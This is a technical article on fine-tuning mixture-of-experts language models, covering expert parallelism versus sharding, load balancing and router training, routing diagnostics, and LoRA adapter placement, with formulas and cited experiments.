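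Sharding moves 22 GB per layer regardless of the number of tokens. Expert parallelism moves 230 KB per token for the round trip, so it moves less data up to nearly 100,000 tokens per GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the break-even point is about 18,000 tokens. Microbatches in fine-tuning usually have a few thousand tokens, so expert parallelism transfers much less. But the order of the layers is fixed, so sharding software can fetch the next layer while the current one runs. Expert parallelism's transfers are harder to overlap with computation because the tokens' destinations depend on the router's output.

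Speed depends on the links between GPUs, which are NVLink inside a server and slower InfiniBand between servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that NVLink achieves about 160 GB/s and InfiniBand about 40 GB/s on the H800s that DeepSeek-AI used. NVIDIA timed the dispatch on H100s for sequences of 4,096 tokens, with DeepSeek-V3's vector size and number of experts. The dispatch took 1.3 milliseconds on eight GPUs and 9.2 milliseconds on 64. NVIDIA's own exchange software roughly halved both times.

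According to the Megatron Core report, unoptimised exchanges take up 40–60% of the running time in a full training run of DeepSeek-V3 across H100 servers. NVIDIA reduced this to under 5% by using faster exchange software and computing on one microbatch while exchanging another's data. DeepSeek-AI also overlapped exchanges with computation when it trained the model, with each layer's experts spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

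DeepSeek-V3's design also limits the traffic. If a token's eight experts are all in different servers, its vector crosses InfiniBand eight times. Experts in the same server need only one copy between them, which the receiving GPU forwards over NVLink. DeepSeek-AI therefore divided the 256 experts into eight groups of 32, put each group in one server and restricted the number of groups the router may select from. Sending a token's vector to four servers takes 57 KB of InfiniBand traffic, compared with 115 KB for eight. The restriction is part of the model's selection rule, so anyone who fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 inherits it, even on a cluster with a different layout.

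For most users, the simplest way to avoid slow exchanges is to keep each group of experts inside one server. NVIDIA recommends this. For larger models, it suggests pipeline parallelism, in which each server stores a different range of layers. Each token then crosses from one server to the next as a single vector.

### Why small batches waste hardware

A dense layer multiplies its weights by all the tokens in a microbatch at once. In DeepSeek-V3, the router distributes the same tokens over 256 experts. With 8,192 tokens and eight experts per token, each expert receives on average

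$$\frac{8{,}192 \times 8}{256} = 256 \text{ tokens}$$

The figure is the same for gpt-oss-120b, which selects 4 of 128 experts.

Giving each expert few tokens is inefficient because the GPU has to read an expert's weights from memory before it can use them. A 16-bit weight occupies 2 bytes and is used in two operations per token, so an expert with $n$ tokens performs about $n$ operations per byte of weights. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At 256 tokens per expert, memory bandwidth limits it to roughly 860 TFLOP/s, not far below its 16-bit peak of 990. A single text of 1,000 tokens gives each expert 31 tokens on average, which lowers the limit to about 105 TFLOP/s, a tenth of the peak. These are upper bounds because they don't count the time spent reading and writing token vectors. Uneven routing also leaves many experts with fewer tokens than the average.

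Expert parallelism helps here by pooling tokens across GPUs. If eight GPUs each process 8,192 tokens, they share one copy of each expert, which receives 2,048 tokens on average. With sharding, every GPU runs all 256 experts on its own tokens, so each expert processes an average of 256 tokens per GPU.

Gradient accumulation, the usual way to train with a large batch when memory is limited, doesn't increase the number of tokens each expert processes at once. It processes several microbatches in turn and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. Four microbatches of 2,048 tokens make a batch of 8,192, but each expert still runs four times, on about 64 tokens each time.

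### The Vector Institute's attempt

In July 2026, the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation, published an account by ElKady and colleagues of how they tried to fine-tune Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B. This model processes text, audio and video, and has 35.26 billion parameters in all. They had four A100 GPUs with 80 GB each. Five sharding set-ups failed:

| Set-up | What went wrong | Peak memory per GPU |
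|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-2, 16-bit | Out of memory on a 14 MiB request for activations | 78.56 GiB |
| FSDP, full sharding | Memory close to the size of the whole model | 77.99 GiB |
| FSDP, sharding only gradients and optimizer state during computation | Full weights stayed on each GPU | 77.99 GiB |
| ZeRO-3, 16-bit | Crash while loading the model | – |
| ZeRO-3 with QLoRA | Crash in the optimizer | – |

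ElKady and colleagues concluded that sparse models are fundamentally incompatible with sharding. They argue that the software has to gather every expert because the router hasn't yet chosen which ones to use, and this pushes memory use back towards the size of the whole model.

The first half of this argument is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because sharding gathers one layer at a time. Qwen3-Omni has as many layers and experts as Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose experts each consist of three matrices of 2,048 by 768. All 128 experts in a layer take up

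$$128 \times 3 \times 2{,}048 \times 768 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.2 \text{ GB}$$

A quarter of the model's 70.5 GB is 17.6 GB, so each GPU should need about 19 GB for weights, or a little over 20 GB if the software fetches the next layer early. With LoRA, that would leave about 60 GB for activations and adapters.

Most of the failures have explanations that would also apply to a dense model. ZeRO-2 keeps all the weights on every GPU by design, and so does the partial form of FSDP while it computes. One of the two crashes came from a conflict between DeepSpeed and the Hugging Face code that loads the model. The other occurred because DeepSpeed split up the 4-bit weights without the scaling information needed to read them. If the 16-bit runs trained all the weights, no kind of sharding could have made them fit on four GPUs, because the training state would take 564 GB at 16 bytes per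 parameter and the GPUs have 320 GB in total.

That leaves full sharding with FSDP, which should have needed far less than 78 GiB for an adapter run. Perhaps the software gathered the whole model at once, or loaded a full copy onto each GPU before dividing it. The version of FSDP may also have contributed. *Chopper* (2025), a study of GPU performance in training, explains that the first version can request memory for the next layer before releasing the previous layer's memory. *TorchTitan* (2024) reports that the second version uses less memory and releases it predictably. But at 1.2 GB per layer, a few unreleased layers would not account for the difference.

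There is also direct evidence that sharding can work. Tao and colleagues used FSDP to train sparse models with up to 47 billion parameters. Databricks' *Fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B model using distributed training* provides code for LoRA on gpt-oss-120b with FSDP2 on eight H100s. The code shards the model layer by layer and attaches adapters to both the experts and attention. Each GPU would store 29 GB of frozen weights and gather about 6 GB of experts at a time, which fits easily. Databricks publishes no memory measurements or results, so its example is weaker evidence than a documented run.

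Sharding a sparse model is therefore possible, though it moves a lot of data for little computation. Each token uses only eight of the 128 experts, but a microbatch of several thousand tokens uses nearly all of them, so gathering all 128 is less wasteful than the per-token figure suggests.

ElKady and colleagues finally got training to work by putting complete layers on individual GPUs, so no GPU had to gather anything. They used QLoRA with adapters on the attention layers only, which reduced peak memory from 70.5 to 17.85 GB. They also used FlashAttention 2, which avoids storing the full table of comparisons between tokens, and computed output scores only for the roughly 350 tokens of the answer instead of the whole input. Short videos then peaked at 15.6 GB, and the longest input, at 28,746 tokens, took 60 GB. Training ran out of memory if any one of these three measures was removed. This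 layout can be slow, because only one of the four GPUs works at a time unless the software keeps several microbatches in progress.

### One busy GPU delays the rest

With expert parallelism, a layer can't finish until every GPU in the group has returned its outputs. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReLibra*, model the time for a layer as the sum of two maxima, taken over all GPUs $g$ in the group:

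$$T = \max_g T_g^{\text{compute}} + \max_g T_g^{\text{communicate}}$$

If four GPUs receive 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,800 tokens, the first three have to wait for the fourth, and the computation takes 1.5 times as long as it would with 1,200 tokens on each. In one measurement by Jin and colleagues, with the experts of Qwen3-235B-A22B spread over 32 GPUs, a layer's forward pass took 1.4 times as long with uneven routing as with balanced routing. One lightly loaded GPU spent 31% of the layer's running time waiting.

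An extra term in the training loss can even out the load by changing which experts the router selects. Hardware-level balancing changes where the experts are placed, without changing the router. Expert reordering swaps experts between GPUs so that the busiest ones don't share a GPU. Reordering isn't enough if one expert receives too many tokens. If a single expert in the example receives 1,500 tokens, no arrangement can bring every GPU down to 1,200. Expert replication solves this by copying the busy expert to a second GPU and dividing its tokens between the copies. Neither method changes what the model computes, apart from rounding.

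DeepSeek replicates experts when it runs its models for users. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a set-up of 144 GPUs with two routed experts each, which leaves room for 32 extra copies beyond the 256 experts. Replication takes more communication in training, because the copies need the latest weights and have to send their gradients back to the original.

Reinforcement learning makes the load harder to predict because its prompts often come from a few narrow fields and trainers usually switch off the balancing methods used in pre-training. In most cases Jin and colleagues measured, more than half of the busiest experts changed from one microbatch to the next, so a plan based on recent batches goes out of date at once.

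The training system ReLibra calculates each expert's exact load from the rollouts instead of predicting it. The inference engine selects experts for every token as it generates the rollouts. ReLibra records these selections, and the training engine reuses them, a technique called routing replay. Because the loads are known before training starts, a separate CPU server can plan where to place the experts while other machines score the rollouts.

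ReLibra plans at two levels to suit the different link speeds within and between servers. Once per batch, it reorders experts across all the servers. It first assigns the busiest experts to the least loaded GPUs, then tries random swaps and keeps mostly those that shorten the estimated time. For each microbatch, it also copies busy experts to other GPUs in the same server over NVLink. Each GPU has room for two copies and reuses the space for every layer, so the copies add at most 1.6% to the memory for parameters.

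Jin and colleagues tested ReLibra on three models with 30 to 235 billion parameters, using 64 to 160 GPUs. Its training throughput was 1.21 to 1.58 times that of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework, and within 6–10% of the throughput in an ideal case where random routing spread the tokens evenly. On reasoning tasks with Qwen3-235B-A22B, reordering alone raised throughput by 12%, and adding replication brought the gain to 46%. ReLibra's throughput was also 6–21% higher than that of DeepSeek's balancing software and a variant of it, even though both received the exact loads in advance.

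These figures cover only the training stage. If training takes a third of each reinforcement learning cycle, with the rest spent generating and scoring rollouts, a 1.5-fold training speed-up shortens the cycle by about 11%. A small team with few GPUs would also gain less. Jin and colleagues found that the imbalance grew as they spread the experts over more GPUs, from 8 to 64. With fewer GPUs, each one stores more experts, so the loads of busy and idle experts partly balance out.

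### Loading a released checkpoint

Developers usually release a model as a checkpoint, a set of files with named weight matrices, in the format of Hugging Face's Transformers library. Expert-parallel software often names and arranges the matrices differently, and each GPU needs only its own experts. A converter has to translate the checkpoint before training and translate the trained model back afterwards so that ordinary inference software can load it.

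ElKady and colleagues at the Vector Institute ran a full forward pass of 48 layers with DeepSpeed's expert parallelism, but they could not load the pretrained weights because DeepSpeed expects experts to follow its own naming scheme. They ended the attempt there because they did not have time to write a converter and adapt the model code. They describe the problem as a general gap in current frameworks, which they say assume training from scratch.

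Megatron Core, the library behind Megatron-LM, is an exception. Its companion tool, Megatron-Bridge, converts checkpoints to and from the Hugging Face format. According to the Megatron Core report, published four months before the Vector Institute's account, a user can load a released model, train it and export it again without converting any files by hand. Megatron Core can also combine expert parallelism with FSDP. Expert parallelism assigns the experts to GPUs, and FSDP then shards each expert among the GPUs that would otherwise hold identical copies. Several reinforcement learning frameworks use Megatron Core for training and Megatron-Bridge for conversion. After each update, they convert the weights again for the inference engine.

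Olmo-core, the training library that Tao and colleagues work on at the Allen Institute for AI, supports expert parallelism. It saves checkpoints in a form that doesn't depend on how many GPUs trained the model, so a run can resume on a different cluster. But Tao and colleagues tested it on pre-training and discuss fine-tuning and reinforcement learning only as possible uses.

The Hugging Face format has changed. According to Unsloth, Transformers used to store a layer's experts as a list of separate matrices and run them one after another. Version 5 stores them as a single block so the GPU can process them together, and Unsloth says the update makes training about six times as fast. Code written for the old list may no longer find the experts. In Databricks' recipe for gpt-oss-120b, for example, the user has to name the expert blocks to apply adapters to them.

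A model of 30 billion parameters may not need to be spread over several GPUs. Unsloth puts the memory needed for 16-bit LoRA on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 63 GB, which would fit on one 80 GB GPU, though the weights alone take 61 GB. In Unsloth's benchmarks with rank-64 adapters on the experts, the same model used about 81 GB even for short texts.

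## Load-balancing losses and training the router

Moving or copying busy experts speeds up training without changing which experts the router selects. Developers usually change the selection too, because an unbalanced router wastes model capacity as well as GPU time.

### How a few experts come to dominate

Before pre-training, the experts and the router in a layer all have random weights, so some experts happen to get higher scores and more tokens. Those experts receive more gradients and improve. Selecting them now lowers the loss more than selecting the others would, so later gradient steps raise their scores further, while experts outside the top $k$ learn nothing. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes this as a positive feedback loop. ElKady and colleagues warn that a model with 128 experts can end up using only a handful. Researchers call this expert collapse or routing collapse.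 *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure sparse models, says that routers don't usually learn to spread tokens evenly without some added mechanism.

A downloaded model is past this stage. All its experts are already trained, and one that gets no tokens during fine-tuning keeps most of what it learned. The danger is that the fine-tuned router stops selecting that expert on other text, where it is still needed.

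### The Switch Transformer loss

The most common remedy is an extra term in the training loss. Google's Switch Transformer, an early sparse language model, uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \alpha E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

$E$ is the number of experts in the layer ($M$ in the earlier formulas), and $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that the router sends to expert $i$. $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives to expert $i$, from a softmax over all the scores. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term.

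With four experts and $\alpha$ left out, if each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and a quarter of the probability, the load-balancing term is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1.0. If expert 1 gets 70% of both and the others get 10% each, the term is 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08.

When each token goes to several experts, $f_i$ is normally expert $i$'s share of all selections, so the fractions still add up to one. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) gives the loss in this form. Software that skips the division by $k$ returns 8 instead of 1 for a balanced Qwen3 layer, so the same $\alpha$ has eight times the effect.

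Only $P_i$ carries a gradient. The fraction $f_i$ comes from counting selections, and a tiny change in the scores usually changes no selection at all, so training software treats it as a constant. For a token with probabilities $p_i$ in a batch of $T$ tokens, the gradient with respect to the router's score $s_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}}}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\alpha E}{T}\, p_i \Big( f_i - \sum_j f_j p_j \Big)$$

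In the unbalanced example, suppose the token's own probabilities are also 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The sum in brackets is 0.52. Without the common factor, the gradient is 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.52) = 0.126 for expert 1's score and 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.52) = −0.042 for each of the others. A gradient step therefore lowers expert 1's score and raises each of the others by a third as much.

*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that balanced routing does not minimise this loss globally, so the loss can fall below 1.0. Suppose there are two experts, and the router gives expert 1 a probability of 0.51 on nine tokens in ten and expert 2 a probability of 1 on the tenth. With $k = 1$, expert 1 gets 90% of the tokens but only 46% of the probability, and the loss term falls to 0.93. A low balancing loss is therefore weak evidence of balance, and it is safer to count the tokens each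 expert receives.

### Other ways to balance

One alternative keeps the formula but changes which tokens count towards $f_i$. Training software often computes the loss on each GPU's microbatch, which may contain only one or two texts. If one of them is a page of Python, the loss pushes its tokens towards all the experts, including those that are no use for code. With global-batch balancing, the GPUs add up their counts first, so code can use some experts and fiction others as long as the load is even across the whole batch. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) compares the two methods on models of 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters and finds that models trained with global-batch balancing perform better and have experts that specialise more by field. Adding up the counts takes very little communication, since each layer has only one number per expert.

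DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on the bias that it adds to each expert's score during selection. After each batch, the software compares the load $f_i$ with the average load $\bar f$ and moves the bias by a fixed step $u$:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\bar f - f_i)$$

The bias makes overloaded experts harder to select and underused ones easier, without sending a balancing gradient to the router. In the first section's example, experts 3 and 2 have sigmoid scores of 0.731 and 0.711. If expert 3 is overloaded, expert 2 is underused and $u$ is 0.001, the gap between their biased scores shrinks by 0.002 per batch, and expert 2 replaces expert 3 after 11 batches. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* that DeepSeek-V3 combines this bias with a balancing loss computed on each sequence.

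The router has one weight vector per expert, and the bias method keeps these vectors more distinct than balancing losses do. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared two otherwise identical models, one trained with the bias and the other with the Switch loss and a z-loss (described below). In the model trained with the losses, the vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, nearly three times that in the bias model. A softmax over all the scores gives every expert some probability, so each token's balancing gradient changes every expert's vector, while the language-modelling loss in that model changes only the vectors of the selected experts.

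Kimi K3 uses quantile balancing, which calculates the bias directly and needs no step size. For each token $t$, let $\tau_t$ be the highest biased score that misses the top $k$. The margin $\tau_t - s_{t,i}$ is then the bias that expert $i$ would need for the router to select it. A balanced expert should get a fraction $k/E$ of the tokens, so the rule is

$$b_i \leftarrow \mathrm{quantile}_{k/E}\{\tau_t - s_{t,i}\}$$

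followed by subtracting the average bias from all of them. For Kimi K3 this fraction is 16/896, or one in 56. In a batch of 56,000 tokens each expert should get 1,000, so its new bias is its 1,000th smallest margin. The next batch uses these biases, so the balance is only approximate.

No single GPU has all the margins, so Kimi K3's training software estimates the quantile by adding up histograms of the margins across GPUs. Neitemeier and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate the quantile exactly. They measured MaxVio, which is how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average. On a model with 7.5 billion parameters, MaxVio was 0.92 when the GPUs averaged their separate quantiles and 0.74 when they used the exact quantile.

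Even then, the balance held only over a whole batch. In a longer run, the busiest expert received 1.44 times the average load over a batch but about 6 times the average within a microbatch, where the load determines how long GPUs wait. Adding a Switch-style loss to the exact method reduced the microbatch imbalance but made the model slightly worse at predicting text. These results come from one model size and one random seed.

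The router z-loss often appears beside these methods but does a different job. *MoxE* (2025) gives it as

$$\mathcal{L}_z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{E} e^{s_{t,i}}\Big)^2$$

The z-loss penalises large router scores, whether or not the load is even. Scores of 2.0, 0.9, 1.0 and −1.0 give a z-loss of 6.6. Adding 10 to all four leaves the softmax unchanged but raises the z-loss to 158. Large scores are a problem in 16-bit arithmetic because the gaps between neighbouring BF16 numbers widen from 0.016 just above 2 to 0.06 near 12. A gap of 0.06 is enough to blur the 0.1 difference between experts 2 and 3. Penalising large scores also stops the router's probabilities from becoming too concentrated early in training.

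### Balancing during supervised fine-tuning

Pre-training batches cover a wide range of subjects, so an even load across experts is a reasonable target. A fine-tuning dataset of legal contracts or school mathematics is narrow, and the original router may send most of its tokens to a minority of experts because those experts handle them best. A balancing loss then trains the router to send some of those tokens to less suitable experts. Without the loss, routing can become more concentrated than the task requires.

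Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, varied the load-balancing coefficient on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b. They attached LoRA to the experts and the router and trained each model on mathematics and on classifying users' intentions. Average accuracy was 68.5% with no balancing loss and fell to 68.1%, 66.8%, 64.6% and 58.6% with coefficients of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The first drop is too small to mean much with test sets of 500 questions, but the trend is clear. At 0.1, the models also scored 8.5 points lower on IFEval, a test of following instructions, than with no balancing loss.

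Side effects on other abilities were less consistent. A second experiment used Qwen3 with a different adapter design. In it, a coefficient of 0.1 reduced intent accuracy from 84.0% to 67.8% and the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 45.3% to 16.9%. After training on mathematics, the same coefficient lowered the mathematics score from 60.0% to 53.4% but raised IFEval from 35.1% to 46.6%. Li and colleagues recommend switching the loss off or using a coefficient of about 0.0001.

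Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, compared fine-tuning with and without the load-balancing loss on Moonlight-16B-A3B, which selects 6 of 64 experts and has two shared ones. They also tried a third option that keeps the router trainable but close to its original behaviour. Before training, they recorded the average probability that the original router gave each expert on each example's prompt and on its answer. During training, they added a bias based on these averages to the router's scores, then removed it before testing. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over three training runs.

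| Method | Trained on maths: maths tests | Trained on maths: other tests | Trained on code: code tests | Trained on code: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing loss | 29.4 | 15.7 | 28.3 | 35.8 |
| Balancing loss | 31.9 | 15.0 | 30.7 | 35.6 |
| Bias towards the original routing | 45.8 | 19.5 | 41.4 | 38.7 |

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the balancing loss helped slightly on the trained subject, which conflicts with Li and colleagues' result. The results may differ because the teams trained different parts of the model. Li and colleagues froze the original weights and added small adapters, so the routing could not change as freely. Lee and colleagues left the experts, attention and router fully trainable, and a little balancing may be better than no restraint.

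The exact form of the restraint mattered little. Penalising the squared distance between the router's weights and their original values,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{mean}_{\ell}\, \lVert W_\ell - W_\ell^{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers, did almost as well as the bias. After training on mathematics it averaged 27.7% over nine benchmarks, against 28.3% for the bias, 20.6% for the balancing loss and 20.3% for neither. This penalty is easy to add to existing training code.

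However, accuracy fell sharply when Lee and colleagues forced every token in a prompt or an answer to use the same experts, the ones the original router favoured on average. This is stricter than freezing the router, which still chooses experts separately for each token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, restraining the router again beat the balancing loss. It beat fine-tuning with no auxiliary loss only on some models, so the large gains on Moonlight may not carry over to others.

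### Freezing the router in reinforcement learning

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, all 48 router matrices together have 12.6 million weights, or 0.04% of the model's total. The reason to freeze the router is stability, since freezing it saves almost no memory.

Trainers usually switch off the balancing loss and the bias updates for reinforcement learning because, as Jin and colleagues explain, pre-training has already shaped the experts. But then nothing constrains how a trainable router distributes tokens among the experts.

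Xiaomi froze the router during reinforcement learning to keep the load on each expert stable, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the company's open-weight models. Each batch had about 25,000 rollouts, mostly from coding tasks.

*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes an earlier method, StableMoE, which trains a router, distils it into a stable copy and freezes the copy for the rest of training. A frozen router can still select different experts after an update, because training elsewhere in the model changes the token vectors it receives. This routing drift causes separate problems in reinforcement learning.

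Freezing the router, as Xiaomi did, may not be necessary in every run. Xiaomi's run was very large, and a short LoRA run with a small learning rate may hardly change the router. In supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues found that adding a small adapter to the router made little difference to average accuracy (68.1%, compared with 68.6% without it). For reinforcement learning, freezing is the safer starting point because it has no drawback and rules out one cause of failure.

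### What the tools do by default

Tools differ in whether they add the balancing loss, update the selection bias and train the router. According to Lee and colleagues, Unsloth disables training of the router layers, and NVIDIA's Megatron-Bridge offers configurations with no balancing or with balancing by bias alone. The Qwen3 configuration in Hugging Face's Transformers library includes a coefficient for the loss, but the library adds the loss only if the user also turns on the output of router scores.

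*Aux loss and balancing*, the documentation for a training library from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a router that uses a bias to balance load. It recommends adding an optional loss on each sequence for runs of more than 100,000 steps, where the bias alone sometimes drifts, but few fine-tuning runs are nearly that long.

Pre-training software may add a balancing loss by default, so users can train with one without knowing it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by about four points, and a user would have no obvious sign of the cause. The loss still affects training when the router is frozen, because its gradient passes through the router to the trainable weights in earlier layers. It also raises the reported training loss. If the software sums the term over 48 layers, a coefficient of 0.01 adds about 0.48 even when the load is balanced, so the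 figure isn't comparable with one from a tool that leaves the term out.

The bias in models such as DeepSeek-V3 is easy to overlook because it isn't updated by gradients. Training code that lacks the update rule leaves the bias at its released value, which is usually what a fine-tuner wants, but code that includes the rule keeps adjusting it even if the user has frozen every router weight. With a step of 0.001, a bias can move by 1.0 in 1,000 batches, which is the full range of a sigmoid score. On a narrow dataset, that could override the router's original scores without visibly changing the balancing loss, which may not be switched on. A conversion script that drops the bias is worse, since it changes which experts are selected from the first token.

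Some software also sets a capacity limit, the most tokens an expert may process in one batch. The limit is usually the average load multiplied by a capacity factor. With 8,192 tokens and 8 of 128 experts selected per token, the average load is 512 tokens per expert, and a capacity factor of 1.25 gives a limit of 640. ElKady and colleagues explain that the software may drop selections above the limit. If narrow data send 3,000 tokens to one expert and the excess is dropped, the expert doesn't process 2,360 of them, and the model trains on incomplete outputs.

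### Measuring the routing

A user can detect most of these problems by running the same few thousand tokens through the original and fine-tuned models and recording which experts each layer selects. The sample should include general text as well as text on the training subject, because concentrating the load on a few experts may be harmless when the text covers only one subject. Lee and colleagues used about 5,000 held-out tokens per subject.

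The simplest measurement is the number of tokens each expert receives. MaxVio summarises this for the busiest expert, and the share of experts that receive hardly any tokens shows how many are barely used. Lee and colleagues compare the loads with those of the original model by adding up the absolute changes in every expert's share and halving the total. If four experts go from 25% each to 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the result is 0.45, which means that 45% of the selections would have to move to restore the original loads.

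Routing entropy puts the spread into one number:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{E} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy $H$ of the experts' shares is 1.39 for four equal experts and 0.94 for the 70% example. The exponential of $H$ gives an effective number of experts, which falls from 4 to about 2.6. The same formula can also measure how widely the router spreads its probability over the experts for a single token. This per-token entropy is separate from load balance, because a router can put all its probability on one expert for each token and still spread the tokens evenly across experts.

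A healthy model can have low routing entropy. In ElKady and colleagues' audit of Qwen3-Omni before any fine-tuning, entropy fell from 3.97 in layer 5 to 3.12 by layer 47, out of a possible 4.85. This is equivalent to a drop from 53 effective experts to 23. A user who expected uniform routing would mistake this drop for collapse, so each layer needs its own baseline, measured on the original weights.

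Neither measurement shows whether individual tokens still go to the same experts. If two equally busy experts exchanged all their tokens, the loads and the entropy would stay the same, but the layer's output would be very different. Top-$k$ overlap detects this change by measuring the share of a token's original experts that the fine-tuned model still selects, averaged over tokens and layers. A token that keeps six of its eight experts has an overlap of 0.75. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning Moonlight with the balancing loss kept the load on each expert close to the original, but only the methods that restrained the router also preserved which experts each token used.

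There is no agreed threshold for any of these figures, so a sudden change matters more than the level.

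## Where to place LoRA adapters

LoRA changes only the parts of a model that have adapters, so the trainer has to choose where to put them. In a dense model, they can go on the attention matrices, the feed-forward matrices or both. In a sparse model, they can go on attention alone, every routed expert, selected experts, the shared expert if the model has one, or the router. Some software can also use a single adapter for all the experts in a layer. At the same rank, the largest of these options trains about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest.

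### Counting the parameters

A rank-$r$ adapter on a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has $r(m+n)$ parameters. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has three matrices, usually called gate, up and down. (This gate is part of the expert and has nothing to do with the router's gate weights.) Gate and up turn a vector of 2,048 numbers into one of 768, and down does the reverse. Each unit of rank on all the experts therefore adds

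$$48 \times 128 \times 3 \times (2{,}048 + 768) = 51{,}904{,}512 \text{ parameters}$$

Attention has four matrices per layer. The query and output matrices measure 2,048 by 4,096, and the key and value matrices 2,048 by 512, so each unit of rank adds

$$48 \times (2 \times 6{,}144 + 2 \times 2{,}560) = 835{,}584 \text{ parameters}$$

The table gives the totals for rank 16, with 8 bytes per parameter for Adam's moments and 16 for the full training state.

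| Adapters on | Parameters per unit of rank | Parameters at rank 16 | Adam's moments | Full training state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every expert | 51.9M | 830M | 6.6 GB | 13.3 GB |
| A quarter of the experts | 13.0M | 208M | 1.7 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Attention | 0.84M | 13.4M | 0.11 GB | 0.21 GB |
| All experts in a layer, one shared adapter | 0.41M | 6.5M | 0.05 GB | 0.10 GB |
| Router | 0.10M | 1.7M | 0.01 GB | 0.03 GB |

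Optimizer memory was trivial in Maeda's attention-only run, but it is substantial with high-rank adapters on every expert. At rank 64, these adapters have 3.3 billion parameters, about as many as the whole model uses for one token. Adam's moments then take 27 GB in 32-bit precision, compared with 0.4 GB for adapters on attention alone. Unsloth measured 81 GB in total at that rank, which matches 61 GB for the frozen weights plus the 20 GB that 16-bit adapters, 16-bit gradients and 8-bit moments would take.

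LoRA also saves less on narrow matrices. Unsloth calculates that a rank-64 adapter for one of these expert matrices is about 11% of the matrix's size, compared with about 2% for a typical dense feed-forward matrix. DeepSeek-V3 has larger expert matrices (7,168 by 2,048) and twice as many experts per layer. Increasing the rank by one across all of its routed experts adds about 410 million parameters, so rank 16 would need 105 GB of training state for the adapters alone.

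### Mixtures of LoRAs are something else

Papers about "LoRA experts" or "LoRA-MoE" often describe a different technique, which adds several adapters and a new router to a model that is usually dense. *SAMoRA* (2026) gives the formula for such a layer:

$$Y = WX + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, B_i A_i X$$

$W$ is the frozen matrix and each pair $B_i A_i$ is a "LoRA expert". The new router produces the weights $g_i$ and must be trained during fine-tuning. *GuiLoMo* (2025), for example, is a method for choosing how many LoRA experts each matrix gets and the rank of each expert.

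In a sparse model, each expert can have its own LoRA adapter. Adapter $i$ runs whenever the original router selects expert $i$, so the adapters don't need a second router.

Adding a mixture of LoRAs to a model that is already sparse can work badly. In *HELLoRA*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied LoRAMoE, a method designed for dense models, to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model that selects 8 of 64 experts per layer. They trained it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 26.9% with rank-4 adapters and 20.7% with rank-32 adapters, although rank 32 trained almost six times as many parameters. Wei and colleagues think the model's router and LoRAMoE's router interfere with each other. *MoE$^2$-LoRA* (2026) tries to avoid such a conflict by using the original router's activations to select LoRA experts from a pool that all the layers share.

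### Attention or experts?

Thinking Machines' influential *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared adapter placements by their loss on instruction-following and reasoning data. It tried a range of learning rates for each configuration, which makes the comparison fairer, since LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning.

Adapters on attention alone did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers alone. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brought no improvement. Both results held for Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model, and for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

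On Llama, attention adapters of rank 256 did worse than feed-forward adapters of rank 128, although each set had about 0.25 billion parameters, so the number of parameters did not explain the gap. The published parameter counts cover only Llama. The comparison on Qwen3 is harder to interpret because the adapters on its experts had a lower rank than those on its attention matrices.

Thinking Machines gave every Qwen3 expert its own adapter and divided the total rank by eight, the number of experts that run for each token. For example, a total rank of 256 gives each expert rank 32. Thinking Machines says it did this to keep the ratio of LoRA parameters to original parameters the same in the experts as in other layers.

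The ratio of adapter parameters to base parameters is actually lower in the experts than in attention. At a total rank of 256, the expert adapters have 1.66 billion parameters, or 5.7% of the 29 billion in the experts. The attention adapters have 214 million, or 23.6% of the 0.91 billion in attention. Equal ratios would require a rank of about 132 for each expert.

The division does keep the combined rank applied to each token constant, since eight adapters of rank 32 add up to 256. This is a reasonable rule, and it limits the size of the expert adapters. But it leaves the comparison on Qwen3 uneven. The expert adapters have nearly eight times as many parameters as the attention adapters in total, but only about half as many for any one token.

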